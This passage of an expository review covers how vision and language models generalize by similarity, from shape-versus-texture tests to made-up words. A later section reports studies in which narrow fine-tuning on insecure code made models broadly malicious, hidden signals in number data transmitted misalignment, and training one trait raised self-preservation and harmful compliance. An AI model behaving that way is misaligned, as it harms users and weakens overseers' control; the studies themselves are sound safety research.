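Partial exposure also creates a correlation of 0.58 between the two features, so the drop might just show that networks pick up correlations. The researchers tested this by training networks on other mixtures with the same correlation, and found little or no drop. This control is weaker than it seems because the other mixtures included some examples of the missing combination, so the networks no longer had to extend what they had learned to a combination they had never seen.

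The same learner can also give opposite results depending on where its examples appear. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) applied the partial-exposure test to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. When the examples were in the training data, the model's answers followed the rule completely. When the examples were in the model's input, its answers were entirely exemplar-based, although further training on sequences that required a rule could change that.

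### A cat with an elephant's skin

The best-known test of a vision model uses cue conflict alone, on networks that are already trained. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) studied four convolutional networks (CNNs), which build up a description of an image from small overlapping patches. All four had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 images, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, using a program that repaints one picture in the style of another. Like the CoinRun levels with a misplaced coin, these images separated two features that had gone together in training, in this case shape and texture.

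People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories. When their answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The same figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

Geirhos and colleagues then retrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. The share of shape answers rose from 22% to 81%, so the network's design didn't force it to prefer texture. With ordinary photographs, it seems the network could use either shape or texture, because cat-shaped animals nearly always have cat fur. A network limited to patches nine pixels across had the right class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary photographs. When the researchers trained and tested such a network on repainted photographs,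 the figure was 10.0%.

### Taking one feature away

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) doubted that the hybrid images tested shape and texture fairly. The elephant's skin covers the background as well as the cat, and it includes colours and pieces of outline. People also answered by clicking on icons of object outlines, which may have encouraged them to judge by shape.

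Instead of setting features against each other, Burgert and colleagues weakened one at a time and measured how much accuracy was left. They used 800 ordinary photographs in the same 16 categories and tested 20 people and 12 networks. To disrupt the shape of the whole object, they cut each photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 × 6 grid disrupted local shape too, meaning the outlines of parts. A filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges weakened texture, and converting to greyscale removed colour. These are the shares of their original accuracy that people and three of the networks kept:

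| | Whole shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures, had the results closest to people's. ResNet-50 with basic training lost far more accuracy when local shape was removed than when texture was weakened. Burgert and colleagues concluded that these networks rely mainly on local shape, and that this reliance may have looked like a preference for texture in the earlier experiment.

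However, the first two columns of the table come from the same operation at two strengths. If the researchers had stopped at nine pieces, they would have found that ResNet-50 with basic training depended slightly more on texture than on shape. Cutting a photograph into 36 pieces also adds false edges and destroys any pattern larger than a piece, so it is hard to say how strong a blur would be a fair match.

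Burgert and colleagues' comparison between different kinds of pictures is less affected by this problem, because they applied the same filters to all of them. They trained networks of the same design on everyday photographs, medical images and aerial images. The medical networks depended more on colour than the others did, and the aerial ones more on texture. So the respects a network uses depend partly on what it has to tell apart.

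### Matching the damage

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put the two kinds of damage on one scale. They described every picture by a fixed set of hand-designed measurements and calculated how well these separated the 16 categories:

J = (scatter between the categories) ÷ (scatter within the categories)

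damage = 1 − J(altered pictures) ÷ J(original pictures)

If J falls from 2 to 1.5, for example, the damage is 0.25. The researchers blurred the pictures to weaken texture and warped them to disrupt shape, each by many different amounts. They then compared blurring and warping that did similar damage. All five convolutional networks they tested kept less accuracy after blurring than after warping, which suggests that the networks rely more on texture than on shape. Burgert and colleagues had concluded the opposite.

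Matching the damage is a clear improvement, but it may not be what reversed the result, because Jiang and colleagues also changed the operations. They used warping instead of shuffling, and an ordinary blur instead of one that keeps edges. Four of the five networks already lost more accuracy to the blur than to the warping at one representative setting of each, before any matching. The blur also affected shape as well as texture, since blurred pictures scored 0.567 on one measure of shape, where an unaltered picture scores 1.

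The common scale also depends on the hand-designed measurements. It works rather like the exchange rate between books and articles in Kroedel and Huber's example, and measuring the pictures differently might give a different rate. Three other ways of calculating how well the categories separate gave broadly similar trends, which is somewhat reassuring. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the operations, networks and pictures they used.

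### How one network can give all three results

A single network could produce the results of all three experiments, even though they seem to contradict each other. For example, a network might add up the evidence for each class. In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the texture contributes 3 points to "cat" and the shape contributes 2. The network recognises the cat if the total is at least 3.75.

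| Test | What happens | Apparent conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Cat's shape with an elephant's texture, forced choice | "Elephant" gets 3 points and "cat" gets 2 | It prefers texture |
| Weaken texture by a fifth, or remove shape completely | "Cat" gets 4.4 points in the first case (recognised) and 3 in the second (missed) | It relies on shape |
| Weaken either feature by half | "Cat" gets 3.5 points with weak texture (missed) and 4 with weak shape (recognised) | It relies on texture |

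The weights are the same in every row. A conflict test shows which feature determines the network's answer when the two disagree. A suppression test shows how much accuracy falls when a feature is weakened. That drop also depends on how much the feature is weakened and how much evidence the network can lose before it makes a mistake. If this network needed only 2 points to recognise the cat, it could do so without either one of the features, though texture would still determine the answer in every conflict.

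*The Shape of Events* (2026) reports that a new training method made a network favour shape more on the hybrid images. It describes this as a shift of preference, not as a strict reduction in the network's reliance on texture.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that the usual preference score is a ratio of shape answers to texture answers. A network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% therefore gets the same score as one that manages 80% and 20%, although the first recognises almost nothing. The hybrid images have this problem. When convolutional networks could choose from all the ImageNet classes instead of just the 16 categories, they named the shape only 4% of the time and the texture 21%, on average.

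Kim and colleagues built a new set of images with clearer shapes and textures, and scored networks by how high the right class ranked in their full list of guesses. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 on the hybrid images and 0.49 on the new ones, where 0.5 means no preference. The new images are easier for people to recognise. But part of the case for the new test is that its results match what the researchers expected from various training methods, and a test chosen for this reason is less able to show that those expectations were wrong.

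The claim that a network "goes by texture" is incomplete in the same way as the claim that two things are similar. Once someone specifies the pictures, the alterations and the scoring method, the claim can be true or false, and engineers can use it. For example, someone whose camera takes blurry pictures needs to know how blurring affects accuracy, but may never encounter an image of a cat with an elephant's skin.

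### The same pieces in a different order

In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network can recognise an object by how its parts are arranged, which tests using conflicting cues or blur don't show directly. They used an image generator to make 16 square pieces that form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. Since both pictures contain the same pieces, a network that uses only the pieces and not their arrangement can't tell them apart.

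A network gets credit for a pair only if it names both animals correctly:

configural shape score = (pairs with both pictures right) ÷ (all pairs)

There are nine categories, so random guessing would score 1/9 × 1/9, or about 1.2%. The 86 trained networks ranged from near that level to close to human performance. A vision transformer divides a picture into patches and can relate any patch to any other. Two vision transformers of the same size had almost equal accuracy on ImageNet (76.4% and 75.0%), but the first, trained on class labels, scored 23.6% on the anagrams, and the second, trained on pictures with text, scored 77.8%.

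Rearranging the pieces creates new outlines where they meet, and a network might recognise those outlines without processing the whole animal. To check, Doshi and colleagues tested networks that can see only small patches. These networks scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, so the joins alone don't seem to be enough to get the answer.

Training on repainted photographs, which had greatly raised ResNet-50's share of shape answers, made little or no difference to the anagram score. Across all the networks, the correlation between the two measures was 0.64. A network can apparently learn to ignore texture without learning much about how an object's parts fit together. For example, it could rely on the outline of an ear.

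In a transformer that scored 61.1%, the researchers limited each patch to information from its close neighbours at one stage of processing. The score collapsed when they did this in the middle of the network, but limiting each patch to distant patches instead had little effect. This is good evidence that the network was using the overall arrangement, because the researchers changed how it worked rather than only observing a correlation. Similarly, *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) found that randomising textures did not affect how well several recent transformers separated objects from their backgrounds.

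The anagrams can't measure how much a network uses texture, because a network that scores perfectly may still depend heavily on fur and feathers whenever they are available. Doshi and colleagues think a good vision system should use both shape and texture.

### Picking the odd one out

All of these tests start with features that the researchers chose. Researchers can instead collect many judgments of similarity and then work out which features would explain them. A person sees three pictures and picks the odd one out, which treats the other two as the most similar pair. For a network, researchers calculate the similarity of each pair from the network's internal activity and take the picture outside the most similar pair as the network's odd one out.

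In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) looked for a small set of dimensions that would predict 4.7 million choices people had made about 1,854 objects, and another set that would predict 20 million simulated choices from VGG-16. They found 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network. Two raters, who didn't know which dimensions came from people and which from the network, then judged whether each was visual (such as "round" or "green"), semantic (such as "related to food"), or a mixture.

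People's choices depended mostly on semantic dimensions, while the network's depended mostly on visual and mixed ones. Even dimensions that seemed to match could differ: people's animal dimension was high for animals, but the network's was also high for cages and mesh. The network often picked the same odd one out as people did while relying on different dimensions, so matching answers are weak evidence that it weights the dimensions as people do. CLIP relied less on visual dimensions than this network did, but still more than people did.

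To call a dimension "semantic", the raters had to judge what its pictures have in common. A separate check using a language model's representation of text found a similar pattern, so the difference probably doesn't come only from the raters. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a related study in which Du and colleagues collected choices from two early models trained on language, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. Each model's choices gave 66 dimensions, which were strongly aligned with people's.

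### Training networks on people's judgments

If networks and people weight things differently, engineers can try to train the difference away. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, first adjusted one network to imitate people's odd-one-out choices. It then judged a large number of new triplets, and the researchers trained other networks on its judgments. To test them, they collected new choices from people at three levels of detail. These are the percentages of triplets on which the networks picked the same picture as most people:

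| Kind of comparison | Before training | After training | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between broad categories | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Within one category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Across a category boundary | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

The gap was largest for broad categories, where the worst network barely beat chance (33.3%). Training closed that gap completely. The trained networks exceeded the agreement among people, which is possible because they only had to match the majority, and individuals often differ from it. Within a category, most networks improved but still fell a little short.

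Before the training, one network represented lizards as close to some plants and fruits because of their texture, colour or background. Afterwards, it put them near other animals. Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested how well the networks could classify pictures after seeing one labelled example of each class, and the training helped in 32 of 40 comparisons. This matters when extending a concept from a few paradigm cases, because a single lizard can then serve as an example of an animal and not just of something green and scaly.

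These gains hold up on judgments that the networks weren't trained on, which makes them more convincing than a good fit to data they were trained on. Researchers learn surprisingly little from a good fit. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) reweighted the features of 20 networks to match people's choices, then used each network in turn to generate artificial choices. They fitted all 20 to those choices from scratch to see which predicted them best. Even with millions of choices, the network that had generated them was the best predictor less than 80% of the time. So when researchers can adjust the weights freely, the network that best predicts people's choices may not be the one whose representations are most like people's.

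Which similarity judgments the researchers use also matters. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) separately measures how well a network agrees with people on which parts of a picture to look at, on broad similarities of meaning, and on fine visual detail, because a network can do well on one of these and badly on another.

The weight people give to each respect also shifts with context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) describes a triplet of pictures showing a dog, a canoe, and a cart with a horse. A model with fixed weights picked the dog as the odd one out because the other two pictures showed vehicles. People, who chose with a picture of a deer in view, picked the canoe because the other two pictures contained animals.

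Born and colleagues therefore let the extra picture set the weights:

similarity of i and j, given context c = xᵢᵀ A_c xⱼ

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the network's descriptions of the two pictures, and A_c is a table of weights that a small added network calculates from the context picture. For any one context, this is a kernel. Letting the weights change with the context improved predictions of people's choices by up to 15% over fixed weights, and it helped even networks already trained on human judgments.

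In this model, the context is always another picture. The model can't represent the purpose of a comparison, so a person looking for something that floats would get the same answer as a person looking for a pet.

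## Testing which similarities language models extend their training by

Made-up words are a good test of how a language model extends what it has learned, because the model can't have memorised the answer. English turns some adjectives into nouns by adding -ity ("availability") and others by adding -ness ("selfishness"). The noun for a made-up adjective like "pepulative" could be either "pepulativity" or "pepulativeness".

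### Made-up adjectives

Adjectives ending in -able mostly form nouns with -ity and those ending in -ish with -ness, while those ending in -ive or -ous vary between the two. In *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) made up 50 adjectives with each of these four endings. They checked that neither the adjectives nor their possible nouns appeared in the public training text of GPT-J, an older language model, and then recorded which noun the model gave a higher probability.

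To find out how GPT-J was choosing, they trained two much simpler models on the real adjectives and nouns in the same text. One learns rules, such as "add -ity after -tive", and how reliable each rule is. The other is the generalized context model, which here compares the sound of a new adjective with the sounds of stored ones. Each model had a version that counted every word once and a version that counted every occurrence, so that common words mattered more. This is how often each version made the same choice as GPT-J:

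| Ending | Rules, words counted once | Rules, every occurrence | Exemplars, words counted once | Exemplars, every occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| -ish | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| -ive | 65.8% | 66.2% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| -ous | 65.7% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 70.3% |

The regular endings can't separate the two explanations, since rules and examples give the same answers. For the other two endings, the exemplar model that counted every occurrence did best. "Pepulative" shows why the models can disagree. Of the nouns formed from real adjectives ending in -lative, 88 end in -ity and only 27 in -ness, so the rule model chose -ity. But GPT-J chose -ness, in line with the very similar-sounding "manipulative", whose noun occurred 1,544 times in the text as "manipulativeness" and 26 times as "manipulativity".

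Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J extends these patterns by analogy rather than by rule. The table alone does not support so firm a conclusion. For -ive, the best exemplar model beat the best rule model by only 2.6 percentage points, which was not statistically reliable. The exemplar model that counted each word once did worse than both rule models. So counting every occurrence of a word seems to matter at least as much as comparing examples.

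Their second argument uses words GPT-J had seen. For every ending they tested, including the most regular, GPT-J was more confident about common nouns like "selfishness" than about rare ones. If it formed these nouns by rule, it should be no more confident about the common ones. This is good evidence that GPT-J stores individual words, but it could still store the familiar ones and use a rule for new ones.

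Twenty-two native English speakers also chose nouns for the made-up adjectives. The exemplar model that counted each word once matched their majority choices best, at 76% for -ive and 64% for -ous. GPT-J matched 63% and 50%, and GPT-4 matched 44% and 40%. People apparently go by similar words too, but don't weight each word by how often it occurs.

### A made-up verb

Wilson and Frank (2026), in *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, tested whether people and language models extend a new verb from active sentences to passive ones. Someone who reads "It blorked that" learns almost nothing about what blorking is, but might still conclude that "That was blorked by it" is good English. People and models first learned from active sentences which nouns could be the subject of "blorked" and which could be the object. Wilson and Frank then tested whether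 they put the same nouns in the right places in passive sentences.

In the first experiment, white things blorked red things, a pattern that fits no known English verb. In the second, buildings blorked vehicles, which is roughly how "house" and "shelter" work. In both, people were about as accurate with passive sentences as with active ones, while all the models were less accurate with passive ones. In the third, humans blorked drinks, a pattern that fits "drink" and "sip". Some models, including BERT and Llama 3.2 1B, were then at least as accurate with passive sentences as with active ones, but others, such as GPT-2, were still less accurate with passive ones.

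Wilson and Frank conclude that people can use the form of a sentence alone, whereas these models need a known verb with a similar meaning. Their largest model had 2.8 billion parameters, very small by current standards, so the leading models may not share this limitation. The human results also exclude 16 of 56 people in the first experiment and 22 of 62 in the second, mostly because they hadn't learned the active sentences well enough.

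In the two studies, models relied on different similarities. They extended the adjectives by sound and the verb by meaning, or at least by the kinds of noun a verb goes with, which is much of what a language model has to learn meaning from. In both cases, the models seem to have relied on particular known words. People abstracted further from particular words, counting each adjective once and treating "blork" as just another verb that takes an object. Being a verb that takes an object is also a way in which "blork" resembles "kick", though a more abstract one than meaning, so the contrast between people and these models isn't simply one between rules and similarity.

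### When training on one task changes behaviour on others

It is harder to say what a whole way of behaving resembles. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further. They used 6,000 examples in which an assistant responded to requests for help with code by supplying code with security flaws, without mentioning the flaws. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also gave harmful or malicious answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% before. With the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

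The training examples shared at least three features: they contained code, the code was insecure, and the assistant was harming someone who had asked for help in good faith. To separate the last two, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the requests to ask for it explicitly, for instance to teach a class about security. Training on the changed examples did not make the model broadly misaligned, and neither did training on secure code. They therefore suspect that the model had extended its training by similarity in the assistant's apparent intent.

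Format mattered too. The fine-tuned model gave more misaligned answers when asked to write its answer in the form of code, even though the question wasn't about code. Likewise, after models were trained on number sequences written by a model instructed to be evil, their misaligned answers were most common when a question had the same layout as the training examples. Format can't be the whole explanation, since the secure examples had the same format. But a question that resembles the training in one respect seems to make the model more likely to extend it in another.

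In December 2025, Betley and a different group of colleagues reported further odd generalizations. According to *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), they found that a model trained to give nineteenth-century names for birds generally acted as if it came from that century. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes a similar case with Qwen3-14B. After being trained only to answer numbers with place names, such as Danzig, the model began to express German nationalism unprompted, although the training data contained no nationalist text.

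These ways of extending the training make some sense, since someone who uses an old name for a bird may well be writing in the nineteenth century. An engineer who wanted only old bird names would have been thinking of the topic, while the model generalized by the kind of speaker who would give such answers. The examples fit both similarities, just as the learner's six vessels fitted both shape and use.

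### Trying to predict the spillover

After seeing what a model does, people can fairly easily find the similarity between its behaviour and its training data, but predicting that similarity is harder. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) asked machine-learning researchers which behaviour a set of training data would cause. These researchers were right in 63% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A leading language model was right 86% of the time on the same 64 data sets.

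Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, studied spillover, the change in one behaviour caused by training another. They chose 24 traits, including power-seeking, cooperation, spitefulness and claiming to be sentient, then raised one trait at a time and measured the others. They used three models and four methods, though not every method suited every model:

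- a system prompt, which is a standing instruction placed before the conversation
- eight examples of the trait in the model's input
- fine-tuning on 50 examples
- reinforcement learning, with the trait's score as the reward

Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait in question. Hunter and colleagues converted each score s to

log((s + 0.5) ÷ (100.5 − s))

which gives more importance to changes near the ends of the scale. A rise from 10 to 20 counts as 0.79, for example, and a rise from 50 to 60 as 0.40. They averaged the results over a trait's test questions and divided by how much they varied. The spillover from trait A to trait B is the change in B's average after they raised A. Other traits typically moved about a quarter as much as the one they were trying to raise.

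The researchers then compared several ways of forecasting the spillover from fine-tuning. Here are the rank correlations between the forecasts and the results:

| Forecast based on | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| System prompts on the same model | 0.58 |
| The average effect of fine-tuning on other traits | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning on the same model | 0.42 |
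| Claude Opus 5.5's predictions | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on examples of no trait in particular | 0.34 |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's predictions about itself | 0.24 |
| Spillover in the opposite direction, from B to A | 0.18 |

The best forecast requires training another model first, so it is little use to someone who wants to know the result before any training. It also doesn't show that the models treat the same traits as similar. They learned from the same examples, so they could be picking up the same accidental features, such as the tone or degree of confidence in an example of cooperation.

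Claude Opus 5.5 could read the definitions and test questions but not the results. Hunter and colleagues gave it various theories to work from. One was that traits pass through data with no visible connection to them, as in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. In that study, number sequences from a misaligned model could make another model misaligned, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Claude did about as well with this theory as with none. Its correlation of 0.35 is not directly comparable to the 86% in Ye and colleagues' test, because ranking hundreds of effects, many of them small, is a different task from identifying a behaviour that a data set is known to cause.

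For the human comparison, Hunter and colleagues matched the traits to ones that psychologists measure, and Claude supplied the known correlations between those traits in people. These correlations helped a little to predict the effects of fine-tuning, and helped more for the pairs most strongly related in people (0.41). But the predictions for cooperation were badly wrong. Fine-tuning on cooperation made the models less agreeable and less caring towards users, and raised their compliance with harmful requests by 0.84. Fine-tuning them to claim sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10.

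The third row of the table is the hardest to explain by similarity, because that forecast did as well as the system prompts while ignoring which trait the researchers trained. Whichever trait they trained, Qwen3.5-9B tended to claim sentience more and care about the user less. On average, its changes were strongly in the direction of the model as it was before its developers trained it as an assistant (a correlation of 0.88). So much of the spillover may come from undoing earlier training rather than from any similarity between the two traits.

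The last row raises another problem. If spillover depended only on a symmetric similarity between traits, raising A should change B about as much as raising B changes A. These two effects were barely related after fine-tuning, although their correlation was 0.56 after reinforcement learning. The general drift could explain some of the asymmetry, because it pushes some traits further than others. But fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also produced rather different spillover, which is a reason to doubt that two traits have a single degree of similarity even for one model. Hunter and colleagues did each run only once, so some of the differences will also be noise.

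### Predicting how far one behaviour spreads

Other researchers have tried to predict how far a single behaviour spreads instead of which other traits will change. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned models under a fixed system prompt and tested whether the behaviour also appeared under other prompts. Their measure of narrowness is

rate under the training prompt − average rate under the other prompts

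If a model mentions goblins in 90% of its answers under the training prompt and 20% under the others, the narrowness is 70 points.

The researchers suspected that a behaviour spreads further when the training prompt brings out a persona close to the model's default, the helpful assistant it presents when it has no special instructions. To measure closeness, they fed each model 10,000 passages of web text under each prompt, averaged its internal activity at the end of the input, and compared that average with the average for no prompt. They did this before fine-tuning, so the measurement is a forecast. Across 15 prompts and four behaviours, including flattery and mentioning goblins, behaviours tended to spread less when the training prompt was farther from the default. The average correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

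Zhao and colleagues also changed the distance to test whether this would change how far a behaviour spread. They trained a model with a "playful" prompt to respond to ordinary web text as it would with no prompt, which reduced the distance from 0.0221 to 0.0014. When they taught it flattery under the playful prompt after this training, the narrowness was 5.6 points instead of 26.0. For goblins, the narrowness fell only from 61.9 to 51.3. Distance from the default therefore seems to affect how far a behaviour spreads, but the size of the effect depends on the behaviour.

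Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, looked at spread between topics. They trained five models to give unsafe advice on one topic, such as medicine, and measured how often they gave it on another, such as DIY. They found that the two rates approximately fit

Φ⁻¹(rate on the new topic) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the trained topic)

Here Φ⁻¹ turns a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. With invented values of −1 for α and 0.5 for β, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would give unsafe DIY advice about 16% of the time. If the medical rate rose to 84%, the DIY rate would rise to about 31%.

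For each pair of topics, one line fitted all five models well. In a fairer test, where the line was fitted to four models and used to predict the fifth, it explained a median of 67% of the variation for unsafe advice and 94% for flattery. There were exceptions, such as one model whose unsafe behaviour spread from extreme sports to medicine much less than the others' did.

Zhao and colleagues need only the model as it was before fine-tuning, while Mukherjee and colleagues need to know how strongly the model learned the behaviour and how other models did on the same two topics. Their α and β in effect measure how alike medicine and DIY are to these models, based on how the behaviour was seen to spread. As with spillover between traits, past results from similar models are more helpful than people's judgments of similarity.

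Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the line depends on which layers they trained. The slope for DIY was 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers on the medical examples, and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. Once a model had learned the medical behaviour well, training the later layers led to less unsafe advice on DIY, so the same examples, learned equally well, can affect advice on other subjects by different amounts.

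### Tracing an answer back to training texts

These forecasts treat the training data as a whole. An influence function is a way to estimate how much one answer depends on one training text. The direct method would be to remove the text, train the model again and see what changes, but nobody can afford to do that for millions of texts. An influence function estimates the result from the finished model:

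influence = gᵀ H⁻¹ h

Here g lists how the model's error on the answer changes with each parameter, and h lists the same for its error on the training text. The Hessian H describes how sharply the total training error curves as the parameters change. A positive result means the model would probably do worse on the answer if it had been trained without the text.

Suppose a model has two parameters, g is (1, 1), and two texts have h = (2, 0) and h = (0, 2). If we ignore the curvature H, both texts have an influence of 2. But suppose the error has a curvature of 1 for the first parameter and 4 for the second, because the rest of the training data constrains the second more tightly. Dividing by the curvature gives the first text an influence of 2 and the second 0.5. Like the path kernel, this calculation compares gradients, but only at the end of training.

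Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, checked such estimates by retraining. They studied 15 grammatical patterns, such as the choice between "themselves" and "itself". For each, they set aside the sentences that contained the pattern and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the training text. Removing those sentences lowered the model's performance on the pattern more than removing similar sentences at random did, for every pattern and in all five models they trained. The median extra drop was about 12 percentage points.

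The influential sentences shared only slightly more vocabulary with the test sentences than random ones did, but their structure was much more similar. Where Dai and colleagues could compare structure, the influential sentences met the conditions for the pattern at a median of 4.7 times the random rate. For instance, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" helped the model with a more complicated sentence about patients who "didn't investigate themselves". This is compatible with the "blork" results, because a model can learn from the structure of sentences whose words it knows and still fail to apply that structure to a verb it has just encountered.

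Influence functions do less well at finding the texts one would expect. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained models with and without the texts that contained a given pattern or fact, then looked at cases that only the model with those texts got right. In the model they trained on the most text, up to 86% of the ten most influential texts for sentences like "There are few cars" contained the pattern. For words like "himself", at most 30% did, though the share was higher in models trained on less text. A simple keyword search found the right texts for these words every time. For facts, at most 35% of the most influential texts contained the fact. In the models trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top texts mentioned only one half of the fact, such as Paris without France.

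Some of those texts may have helped, since reading about Paris often makes "Paris" a more likely answer to many questions. But the method has known weaknesses. The formula assumes that training has reached a point where any change would increase the error, which is rarely true of neural networks. Its results can vary with the random details of training. It can also miss texts that matter only as a group. If a hundred texts state the same fact, removing all of them would change the model's answers, but removing just one may not.

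The result also depends on the exact question. For some of the patterns, Sindlinger and colleagues could find the relevant texts only by subtracting each text's influence on the wrong sentence from its influence on the right one. To learn why a model called the coffee vessel a bowl, one would probably also have to ask which texts made "bowl" more likely than "cup". Otherwise, the search might return mostly texts about coffee.
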